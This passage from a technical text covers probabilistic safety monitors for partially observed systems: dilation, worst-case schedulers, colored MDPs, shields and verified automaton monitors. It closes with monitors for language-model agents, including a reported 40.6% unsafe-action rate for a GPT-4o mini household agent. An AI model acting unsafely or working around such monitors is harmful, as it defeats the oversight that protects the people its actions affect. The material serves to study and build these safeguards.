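A filter must also avoid discarding schedulers permanently. Suppose one hypothesis about the agent gives the first reading probability 0.05 and another gives it probability 1. With $\rho=0.1$, the filter drops the first hypothesis. If that hypothesis gives each of the next nine readings probability 0.9 and the other gives each 0.5, the dropped hypothesis gives the whole trace about ten times the probability that the other does, but it is no longer in the set. Kovach calls this a *primacy effect* and shows that only $\rho=0$ is sure to avoid it. The linear program avoids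 it by testing every scheduler against the complete trace each time.

Halpern and Leung prefer weights to a cut-off, partly because the value of $\rho$ is somewhat arbitrary. They weight each hypothesis by its likelihood relative to the best one, and use these weights to compare how much the decision-maker could regret each action. A monitor that multiplied each scheduler's risk by such a weight would report the largest joint probability of danger and trace divided by the largest probability of the trace. This is the same ratio that was too low after off, off, off. Halpern and Leung also warn that likelihood weights make sense only if the source of the data is stable, and a driver who has behaved predictably so far may behave differently at the next crossing.

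The theory of updating doesn't settle which rule to use. Grove (2009), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, shows that the axioms that single out conditioning for one probability measure are far from sufficient to do so for sets of measures. Sets require a longer and less compelling list of axioms. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) argues that choosing an updating rule always means assuming something about how the missing information arose. For a monitor, that assumption is about the agent.

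### When every report raises the risk

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a system is in danger, with heads meaning danger. An agent sees the coin and reports it, either truthfully or inverted. Before the report, the risk is 1/2 under every scheduler. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the agent reports "heads" when the coin shows heads, and $\beta$ the probability that it does so when the coin shows tails. After the report "heads", the risk is

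$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},$$

which can be anything from 0 to 1. The same is true after the report "tails". A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 is therefore silent before the report and raises an alarm after it, whatever the report is.

Statisticians call this *dilation*, where the range of possible probabilities for an event widens whichever observation arrives. Walley gave a similar example with two coin tosses in 1991, and Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed the effect in 1993. Dilation requires a set of probabilities that leaves open how the observation and the event depend on each other. If the agent had to ignore the coin and choose its words at random, the risk would stay at 1/2.

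For any one agent, the risk still averages 1/2 over the two reports. With a truthful agent, the risk is 1 after "heads" and 0 after "tails", and with an agent that always inverts, it is the reverse. The monitor takes its maximum from the truthful agent after "heads" and from the inverting agent after "tails", so it gives a risk of 1 both times, although no single agent would produce that result.

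Dilation can lead to worse decisions than having no report. Suppose a vehicle blocks the runway on 10% of approaches, and someone who can see it radios "clear" or "blocked", truthfully or not. The loss is 100 for landing on a blocked runway, 0 for landing on a clear one, and 30 for going around. Without the radio, the average loss from landing is 10. After either message, the worst-case loss from landing is 100, so a cautious pilot always goes around, for a loss of 30.

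Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, prove that if nothing is known about how an observation relates to the hidden fact, ignoring the observation gives the best guaranteed average. They compare this to a doctor who ignores a patient's address when deciding between flu and tuberculosis, not knowing how the disease varies between neighbourhoods. A uniform prior on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also removes the dilation, since the risk stays at 1/2 after either report. But they show that updating such a prior on a small sample of past cases can lead to worse decisions than ignoring the observation.

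A monitor can't simply adopt the advice to ignore the message. If the person on the radio truthfully says "blocked", a pilot who ignores the message will hit the vehicle. Ignoring the message limits the average loss over all approaches, whereas the trace risk bounds the danger after each particular message.

In later work on decisions, Grünwald and Halpern explain the difference as two games against an opponent. Ignoring the observation can be best in the first game, where the opponent picks a probability distribution before the observation, while conditioning is best in the second, where the opponent picks it afterwards. The trace risk corresponds to the second game, because it takes a new maximum over schedulers for each trace. A real driver can't choose a past strategy after the sensor has reported, but the monitor needs this maximum for its bound to hold after every trace for every driver.

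The two games agree if the set of distributions is *rectangular*, which roughly means that it contains every combination of the beliefs possible after each reading. The set in the coin example isn't rectangular, because combining "certainly heads" after one report with "certainly heads" after the other would require a coin that always lands heads.

A cleverer monitor couldn't remove the ambiguity, because heads with a truthful agent and tails with an inverting agent both produce the report "heads", so any rule treats them alike. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for rules that certify actions as safe. For a rule to certify landing with probability at least 0.95 in a safe situation and at most 0.01 in a dangerous one, the two situations must differ considerably in the observations they produce. If they don't, the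 remaining options in the paper are a design-time argument that rules out the dangerous situation or an action that is safe in both.

Even partial knowledge of the agent narrows the range. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* analyses the three-prisoners problem, in which one of three prisoners will live, each with probability 1/3. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die. The jailer can't lie, but may name either b or c if a will live. If the jailer names b with probability $\alpha$ in that case, a's chance of living after hearing "b" is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, which lies between 0 and 1/2. The range is the same after "c". The probability still dilates from 1/3 to this range, but ruling out lies keeps the upper limit at 1/2.

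### Worst cases at different times

The maximum can also come from different possible behaviors of the agent at different times. Suppose an agent goes left or right once, and the readings give no clue which. Going left is dangerous only at step one, and going right is dangerous at step two but not at step one. The monitor reports a risk of 1 at both steps, at step one because the agent may have gone left and at step two because it may have gone right.

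Both reports are correct upper bounds, but adding them gives 2, which overstates the total risk. An agent that goes left with probability $p$ has a risk of $p$ at step one and $1-p$ at step two, so its two risks always sum to 1.

Each verdict in a series is a separate bound, so the series doesn't describe how the danger to one system developed. If a display stays at 1, an operator might conclude that the system has been in danger the whole time, even when no agent could have caused that. To bound the danger over both steps, the engineer has to define a risk for the whole period and maximise it over schedulers, with the same scheduler used throughout. As with accumulated damage, this can be much harder to calculate.

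### Agents that see less than the monitor assumes

Because the schedulers in the trace risk can use the entire hidden path, the monitor can overestimate what a real agent can do. Suppose a driver in thick fog is between two parallel runways, and an aircraft is about to land on one of them, with either equally likely. The driver goes left or right. A scheduler that uses the aircraft's position can always send the driver onto its runway, so the trace risk is 1. A driver who can't see the aircraft will choose its runway half the time, so the real risk is 1/2.

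The bound still holds, because a scheduler that sees everything can also ignore what it sees and so behave like the driver in the fog. But the bound is twice the real risk. In their robust POMDPs, Bovy and colleagues give the environment its own observations, separate from the planner's, so the modeller has to state explicitly what the environment can see.

*Colored MDPs* are a way to impose such limits. Each state has a color, and a *color-consistent* policy must choose the same action in all states of the same color. In the fog example, the two states that differ only in the aircraft's runway share a color. The driver then has two color-consistent policies, "always left" and "always right", and each has a risk of 1/2. Each color-consistent policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a model with no choices left to make, so a colored MDP compactly describes a family of chains.

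The restriction makes the computation harder because a choice in one state now fixes the choice in others, so an ordinary backward pass can no longer choose the worst action separately in each state. Češka and colleagues note that deciding whether some color-consistent policy reaches a target with at least a given probability is NP-hard, even without conditioning on evidence.

Coloring doesn't tighten every loose bound either. If the agent in the coin example had to decide whether to invert the report without seeing the coin, the risk after either report could still be anything from 0 to 1.

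A coloring can also be so strict that the bound fails. Some dangers arise only if the agent waits in a state and then enters from it, which is why the worst-case schedulers need to count steps. If both moments share a color, the monitor reports no risk, even though a real driver who counts steps could wait and then enter. In an unrolled model, the engineer can avoid this by giving each time step its own colors. If the driver remembers earlier sights or signals, the states and colors have to include that memory too.

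Češka and colleagues extend a method called *abstraction refinement* to conditional probabilities in colored MDPs. To find out whether any consistent policy reaches a threshold $\lambda$, it proceeds as follows:

1. Ignore the colors and compute the highest conditional probability over all policies. If it is below $\lambda$, no consistent policy reaches $\lambda$ either.
2. If it is at least $\lambda$ and the policy that attains it is consistent, the answer is yes.
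3. Otherwise, find two states of the same color in which that policy chooses different actions. Create two smaller problems, each of which forbids one of these actions in both states, and repeat the procedure on each.

Every consistent policy remains possible in at least one of the smaller problems, while the inconsistent policy is excluded from both. In the worked example, the threshold is 0.6 and the highest value without colors is 2/3. The policy that attains it chooses different actions in two states of the same color. In one of the smaller problems, no policy can produce the evidence. In the other, the highest value is 5/9, which is below 0.6. No consistent policy therefore reaches the threshold, although the bound without colors did not rule one out.

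The method can rule out a great many policies at once. One landing benchmark has only 51 states but about $1.3\times10^{12}$ color-consistent policies. Češka and colleagues solved it in 58 seconds with floating-point numbers and 204 seconds with exact arithmetic, using the fast threshold test for each subproblem. A second landing benchmark, with about $1.8\times10^{14}$ policies, took 21 and 39 seconds. With the older restart construction and floating-point numbers, neither benchmark finished within the 15-minute limit.

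The number of policies is a poor predictor of difficulty. Every method tested failed on a model of a ladder-shaped network, even though it had about $8.6\times10^{11}$ consistent policies, fewer than either landing benchmark.

The landing benchmarks test before deployment whether a proposed monitor can miss an alarm, so a minute is acceptable there, but it would be far too slow for a verdict after every reading. A monitor in operation could start with the unrestricted bound and raise no alarm if that bound is below the threshold. If the bound is above the threshold, the monitor could refine it for as long as time allows and raise the alarm if any subproblem remains undecided. Stopping early could cause a false alarm but not a missed one, provided the coloring allows everything the real agent can do.

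## From a risk estimate to an alarm

So far, the state risk has been a given number for each hidden state. An engineer has to derive these numbers from a safety requirement, then decide how high the reported risk must be before the system reacts and how it should react.

### Deriving the state risk from a requirement

Take the requirement "no collision within $h$ steps". Let $r_k(s)$ be the highest probability, over all schedulers, that a run starting in state $s$ reaches a collision within $k$ steps. In a collision state this is always 1. In every other state, $r_0(s)=0$ and

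$$r_k(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a)(s')\,r_{k-1}(s')\qquad(k\ge 1).$$

A program computes $r_1$ from $r_0$, then $r_2$ from $r_1$, and so on up to $r_h$, which is the state risk. The formula doesn't use any readings, so the program can run before deployment. The monitor stores one number per state and averages them over each belief it considers.

Wilcox's method of pairing each system state with an automaton state also works for requirements about the order and timing of events. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses it for traffic laws, one of which requires a car to start within ten seconds once the light is green and the way is clear. The automaton starts a countdown of 100 control cycles when this condition becomes true, cancels it when the car moves, and enters a violation state if the count runs out. "No violation within $h$ steps" then has the same form as the collision requirement.

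Suppose the two-state system with the light is a machine that is still idle. Once an operator starts it, every step that begins in B causes an accident with probability 1/10. No accident can happen in A, but the agent may move the machine to B. Over one step, the risk is 0 from A and 0.1 from B. Over two steps, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 from B, and 1/2 × 0.1 = 0.05 from A if the agent moves. The trace risk uses the highest possible probability of B, which is 21/22 after off, on, on and 5/14 after off, off, off.

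| Horizon $h$ | State risk of A | State risk of B | Trace risk after off, on, on | Trace risk after off, off, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The trace risk here contains two worst cases, one for the agent's past choices and one for its future choices. Computing them separately doesn't loosen the bound, because an agent that sees the state can follow the worst strategy from that state, whatever it did before.

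### A lookup table for two water tanks

*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) splits the work this way for systems with continuous states. The test system has two draining water tanks and a controller that can refill only one at a time. The level sensors are noisy and occasionally report a tank as completely empty or full. The monitor estimates the probability that neither tank will run empty or overflow within ten steps.

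Dividing each tank's level into 101 intervals makes the model finite. Each interval covers many exact levels, so one step may lead from it to any of several others, and the model does not specify which. Combining the tanks' intervals with the possible controller commands gives 51,005 starting points. The model checker PRISM computed the lowest probability of staying safe from each one, which took about 24 hours with 50 copies running in parallel. During operation, a Bayesian filter maintains a belief about the levels, and the monitor averages the stored probabilities, weighted by that belief.

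This monitor tracks only one belief. The tanks' controller is a known program, so the filter doesn't have to consider different ways the controller might have behaved, and the worst case applies only to the future. Cleaveland and colleagues wanted to avoid the computation needed to track belief sets and unroll the model during operation.

A tank ran empty or overflowed in 74 of 500 trials, each 50 steps long. On average, the reported probability of safety differed from the observed frequency by 0.0025, compared with 0.0157 for a simpler monitor that looked up only the mean estimated level. In one failed trial, a tank overflowed at step 42, and the reported probability of safety began to drop around step 30, roughly as early as a ten-step horizon allows.

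Cleaveland and colleagues also prove that the monitor is conservative, meaning the system stays safe in at least a fraction $p$ of the cases where the monitor reports a probability $p$ of staying safe. The proof assumes that the model never overstates safety and that the filter's probabilities match real frequencies. Simulations supported both assumptions but can't prove them.

A third, more doubtful assumption is that, given the true state, the monitor's report contains no further information about whether the system will stay safe. But the controller acts on the estimated water level, so a bad estimate can lead to an overflow. The monitor distinguished safe from unsafe situations almost as well as one that knew the true levels. Cleaveland and colleagues suspect that the belief contains information about how accurate the estimator will be in the near future. If they are right, the third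 assumption fails in their test system.

### Handing control to a simpler system

An alarm is useful only if something can respond to it. In *run-time assurance*, a complex controller normally runs the system, a monitor watches it, and a switch hands control to a simpler fallback when the monitor raises an alarm. For the landing aircraft, the complex controller flies the approach and the fallback makes the aircraft climb away. The complex controller may contain a neural network that nobody knows how to verify. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes an architecture meant to keep the system safe even if such a component behaves unexpectedly.

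Aviation has a standard for this design, F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), drops that restriction from its title. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at design time, and also covers off-the-shelf functions whose makers didn't follow traditional aerospace processes. ASTM requires the components of the run-time assurance system to meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment, so the monitor and the fallback need the scrutiny that the complex controller doesn't get.

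The fallback also changes which state risk the monitor should use. The probability of a crash if the complex controller carries on for $h$ steps ignores the possibility of switching later. Let $f(s)$ be the probability of an accident if the fallback takes over in state $s$. The risk of waiting for one more verdict and switching then is

$$w(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a)(s')\,f(s').$$

Suppose the aircraft can always go around safely two steps before touchdown, but one step before touchdown it can no longer climb away. Far from the runway, waiting adds no risk, so $w$ is 0 even if a vehicle is crossing. Two steps before touchdown, $w$ jumps to the probability of a collision on landing, because a later alarm could not prevent it. A monitor that uses $w$ raises no alarm while there is time to wait for better readings, which is an advantage when the sensor improves as the aircraft gets closer. However,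 the calculation depends heavily on $f$, and if an engineer overestimates how late the aircraft can climb away, the alarm comes too late.

If nobody can model the complex controller, the engineer can leave its decisions open, like the driver's.

### Threshold, horizon and time to act

Where to put the threshold depends on what the two kinds of error cost. Suppose a safe landing costs nothing, a collision costs $L$ and going around costs $c$. With a collision probability of $p$, landing costs $pL$ on average, so going around is better when

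$$p>\frac{c}{L}.$$

The losses of 100 and 30 from the radio example give a threshold of 0.3. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a go-around, the threshold is 0.0001. In the landing model, both calculated beliefs gave the worst state about this probability after the readings "right", "middle", "left". With a threshold this low, small errors in the model can change the monitor's verdict.

The rule assumes that $p$ is known. If the monitor compares the trace risk with the threshold instead, and the model is right, it can err only by going around unnecessarily. But these false alarms add up over an approach. If each of 100 verdicts had an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, 63% of safe approaches would end in a go-around. Successive verdicts share most of their evidence, so the real figure would usually be lower, but judging a false-alarm rate per reading still requires knowing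 the number of readings.

The right threshold depends on the horizon. With a threshold of 0.5, the idle machine never triggers an alarm at a horizon of three steps, since even the state risk of B is only 0.27. At ten steps, both traces in the table trigger one. A longer horizon also makes the readings matter less. At one step, the risk after off, on, on is 2.7 times the risk after off, off, off, but at 20 steps the two are nearly equal, because the worst agent has plenty of time to reach B from A. But if the horizon is shorter than the time needed to compute a verdict and complete the fallback, the warning comes too late to use.

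Wang and Wei measured this trade-off in simulation on Apollo, an autonomous driving system. The table shows how long before a violation their monitor raised the alarm in four of the seven scenarios, and its false-alarm rate on safe runs. They set thresholds on the probability of remaining safe, and the table lists the equivalent thresholds on risk.

| | Risk above 0.7 | Risk above 0.5 | Risk above 0.3 |
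|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Collision during a left turn | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| Another collision | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
| Red-light violation | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| Another red-light violation | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |

Wang and Wei count this as detecting every violation in advance. But 0.01 seconds is less than the roughly 0.1 seconds their monitor takes to compute a verdict, so no car could have used that warning. The 38.66 seconds in the last column aren't useful either, because at that threshold the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run. Warning times in the two scenarios with the same red-light law differ by more than six seconds at the strictest threshold that gave no false alarms, so an engineer can't choose the threshold from the requirement alone.

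Engineers can also use two thresholds. The monitor must raise an alarm when the risk is above the upper threshold and must not raise one when the risk is below the lower threshold. Between the two, either verdict counts as correct. The monitor can be considerably simpler if it doesn't have to distinguish between risks such as 0.29 and 0.31, a difference that rarely matters.

### Blocking actions in advance

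A shield intervenes one decision earlier than an alarm. Before deployment, a program computes how likely a violation is for each state and action, assuming the controller takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. During operation, the shield removes the actions whose risk is too high and lets the controller choose among the rest. It can correct a single command without aborting the landing. The shield needs access to the controller's commands, and it must never let the system enter a state where every action is too risky. A monitor has neither requirement, so an engineer can attach one to a system whose controller can't be inspected or changed.

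Shielding is harder when the state is hidden. Van der Maas and Junges note that it has worked well in fully observable models but researchers have studied it less under partial observability. The example they cite, by Carr and colleagues, handles only *qualitative* properties, which depend on what is possible, not how probable it is. Like a monitor that tracks only the set of possible states, such a shield has to forbid landing even if the probability that the vehicle is in the way is only 0.0001.

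### A monitor that is only a table

Filtering and unrolling both require the device to store a model of the system and do arithmetic with it after every reading. An embedded processor may have little time for this, and safety engineers would have to examine the solver as well as the model. The alternative is to do this computation in advance and install only the result on the device.

Van der Maas and Junges use a *finite automaton* to decide whether to raise an alarm. The automaton has a fixed number of internal states, each marked "alarm" or "no alarm", and a table that gives the next state for each current state and reading. Each verdict takes one lookup, so the time per reading is constant and there are no rounding errors.

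The automaton requires no arithmetic, and an engineer can check its verdicts before installing it, but it doesn't necessarily save memory. For a landing model with 128 states, 440 transitions and 32 possible readings, the automaton has 394 states and therefore 12,608 table entries, which take about 25 kilobytes at two bytes per entry. The forward algorithm would need to store only the 440 transition probabilities, the state risks and a belief.

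Their icy-road model is small enough to check by hand. The car starts on a dry road. From there it goes to an icy stretch with probability 9/10 and off the road with probability 1/10. From an icy stretch it returns to a dry one with probability 1/2, stays on ice with probability 1/4 and leaves the road with probability 1/4. Once off the road, it stays there. Three paths can produce the readings dry, icy, icy:

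| Hidden path | Probability |
|---|---|
| dry, icy, icy | 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40 |
| dry, icy, off the road | 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40 |
| dry, off the road, off the road | 1/10 × 1 = 4/40 |

The last two end off the road, so the risk is 13/40 divided by 22/40, or 13/22. After only a dry reading and then an icy one, the risk is 1/10. With an alarm threshold of 1/4, a correct monitor must therefore raise an alarm after the second icy reading in a row but not after the first. A three-state automaton does this. It is in the first state after a dry reading, the second after one icy reading, and the third, the alarm state, after two or more in a row.

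Van der Maas and Junges check this automaton for traces of up to three readings. In this example it is also correct for longer traces, because every dry reading leaves only one possible hidden state and more icy readings only raise the risk. In other models, old readings can matter for much longer, but the check still covers only traces up to a chosen length. This limit on past readings is separate from the horizon $h$, which concerns the future and is already part of the state risk.

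### Why checking the automaton is hard

Computing the risk of one trace in an HMM is easy, but checking an automaton means ruling out errors on every trace up to the length limit, and the number of traces can grow exponentially with their length. Van der Maas and Junges prove that deciding whether the automaton is correct is *coNP-complete*. If the automaton is wrong, a single misclassified trace is enough to prove it, and running the automaton and the forward algorithm on that trace quickly confirms the error. But computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find such a trace or show that none exists.

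The hardness proof translates satisfiability, a standard logic puzzle, into a monitoring problem. Given a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$", the task in satisfiability is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes all the clauses true. The HMM in the proof first picks a hidden clause at random. It then produces a random reading, "true" or "false", for each variable, and ends in a dangerous state exactly when these values satisfy the hidden clause.

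Each sequence of readings is equally likely whichever clause the system picked, so the readings don't reveal the clause. The risk of a complete trace is therefore the fraction of clauses that its values satisfy. With the clauses "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or $x_3$", the readings true, false, false have a risk of 1/2, and true, false, true have a risk of 1. With a threshold just below 1, a monitor that never raises an alarm is correct exactly when no choice of values satisfies all the clauses, so a fast way to check monitors would also solve the puzzle quickly.

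The same construction shows that even approximating the highest risk of any trace is hard. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate it with an error below a certain fixed value.

### Searching for a missed alarm

A search can still be fast on many practical models. Van der Maas and Junges turn the search for a missed alarm into a search over colored MDPs, in which a policy must make the same choice in all states of one color:

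1. Run the HMM and the automaton together, so that each combined state records the hidden state and the automaton's verdict.
2. Unroll the combined model up to the length limit, with the same target and safe end state as in the restart construction.
3. At every step, let a policy pick the next reading. Send runs that would produce a different reading back to the start, and do the same with runs that end in an alarm.
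4. Give all states at the same time step one color.

The colors ensure that each policy corresponds to a single trace. Without them, a policy could pick "icy" in one hidden state and "dry" in another. With the colors in place, the policy's probability of reaching the target is the risk of its trace. The monitor misses an alarm exactly when some color-consistent policy reaches the target with a probability above the threshold.

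If an automaton raises the alarm only on the third icy reading, a policy that picks "icy" twice reaches the target with probability 13/40 in each attempt and returns to the start with probability 18/40. Its overall probability $p$ of reaching the target satisfies $p=\tfrac{13}{40}+\tfrac{18}{40}p$, which again gives 13/22. This is above 1/4, so the search has found a missed alarm, the sequence dry, icy, icy.

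The policy first picks a trace length, so that shorter traces are included. To find false alarms, the search keeps the runs that end in an alarm and looks for a policy that reaches the safe state with high probability. In both cases, the tool PAYNT searches for the policy using heuristics and exact arithmetic.

### Learning a correct automaton

The search makes it possible to build monitors automatically. Van der Maas and Junges combine it with *L\**, an algorithm from 1987 that learns an automaton by asking questions:

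1. The learner asks whether the monitor should raise an alarm on particular traces. The forward algorithm computes the risk of each and compares it with a threshold.
2. When the answers are sufficient to define an automaton, the learner proposes it.
3. A quick test compares the proposal with the correct verdicts on randomly sampled traces. If it finds no error, the full search looks for missed and false alarms.
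4. If either finds a misclassified trace, the learner uses it to improve the automaton and asks further questions. If the full search finds none, the automaton is correct up to the length limit.

If the engineer sets two thresholds, the learner uses a third one between them for its questions, while the search accepts either verdict when the risk falls in the gap. The gap leads to smaller automata because the learner can stop as soon as it has any acceptable monitor.

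L\* needs an answer for every possible sequence of readings, including ones that the HMM can't produce or that exceed the length limit. Van der Maas and Junges count all of these as safe and call the decision arbitrary for impossible traces. This isn't a good default for a device in service, because the learned monitor may raise no alarm when the readings don't fit the model or the trace exceeds the limit. An engineer would have to add an alarm for impossible readings and stop relying on the automaton when the limit is reached. Restarting it would be sound only if the system were back in its starting condition.

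### How far the method gets

The test models included snakes and ladders, a scaled-up icy road, and versions of the airport, refuelling and evasion problems without open choices. The table shows how long it took to verify some of the final, correct monitors with both thresholds at 0.3.

| Model | HMM states | Possible readings | Longest trace | Monitor states | Missed alarms ruled out | False alarms ruled out |
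|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL | 132 | 72 | 10 | 31 | 6 s | 6 s |
| EVADE | 385 | 325 | 9 | 288 | 80 s | 79 s |
| AIRPORT-A | 128 | 32 | 10 | 394 | 1,257 s | 470 s |
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 4 | 16 | 489 | 1,439 s | 4,854 s |

For REFUEL, van der Maas and Junges report correctness on $10^{22}$ traces. Ten readings with 72 possible values each can form only about $4\times10^{18}$ distinct traces, so the reported number is too high to be a count of those and may count hidden paths instead. The search took six seconds, whereas checking the traces one at a time would be infeasible in either case.

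The problem quickly gets harder as traces get longer. On an icy-road model with only three hidden states, ruling out false alarms took less than a second for traces of up to ten readings and 1,246 seconds for traces of up to 25. At ten readings per second, 25 readings cover two and a half seconds of driving. Finding an error in a bad monitor is much easier than proving a good one correct. For an early, nearly trivial monitor of AIRPORT-A, the search took two seconds to find a missed alarm with a risk of 0.32.

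To find out whether verification was worth the effort, they also trained monitors with the same learner but only random testing, using up to 100,000 sampled traces. In 6 of 38 benchmarks, the resulting monitor failed to raise some alarms, and testing had not caught the errors. None of these monitors raised false alarms. Some learning runs timed out, and neither method was consistently faster. With two thresholds, set to 0.1 and 0.35, the verified monitors were two to five times smaller than with a single threshold, and learning was also much faster on some models.

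All of this applies only to HMMs, not to models with open choices. Extending it to those models looks easier for missed alarms, since a search for one could choose the trace and the agent's behaviour together, with colors restricting only the choice of trace. A false alarm is a trace whose risk is low under every scheduler, so the search would have to find one trace and check it against all possible agents, which is a different kind of problem from finding a single good policy.

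### Monitors for language-model agents

Researchers have recently built similar monitors for language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as editing code or operating a household robot. Wang and Wei's monitor, first published as *Pro2Guard* (2025), uses a Markov chain learned from 30 logged runs of each household task. Koohestani's *AgentGuard* (2025) updates an MDP as an agent works, with a bug-fixing agent as the example. Both monitors treat the observed abstract state, such as "stove on, robot outside the kitchen", as correct instead of tracking a belief, so if a sensor wrongly reports that the stove is off, they evaluate the risk of the wrong state. Koohestani requires developers to define the states by hand and suggests ideas from POMDPs for future work. Wang and Wei warn that a state that leaves out relevant history can make the risk estimates wrong.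 In Wang and Wei's household test with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the unsafe rate was 40.6% and task completion was 59.4% without a monitor. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt when the estimated risk reached a threshold reduced the unsafe rate to 14.1% and task completion to 47.7%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced them to 2.6% and 10.4%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) accounts for imperfect detectors, such as one that sometimes fails to recognise personal data. It gives an upper bound on the probability that an agent violates a security policy, and the bound holds however the detectors' errors are correlated.
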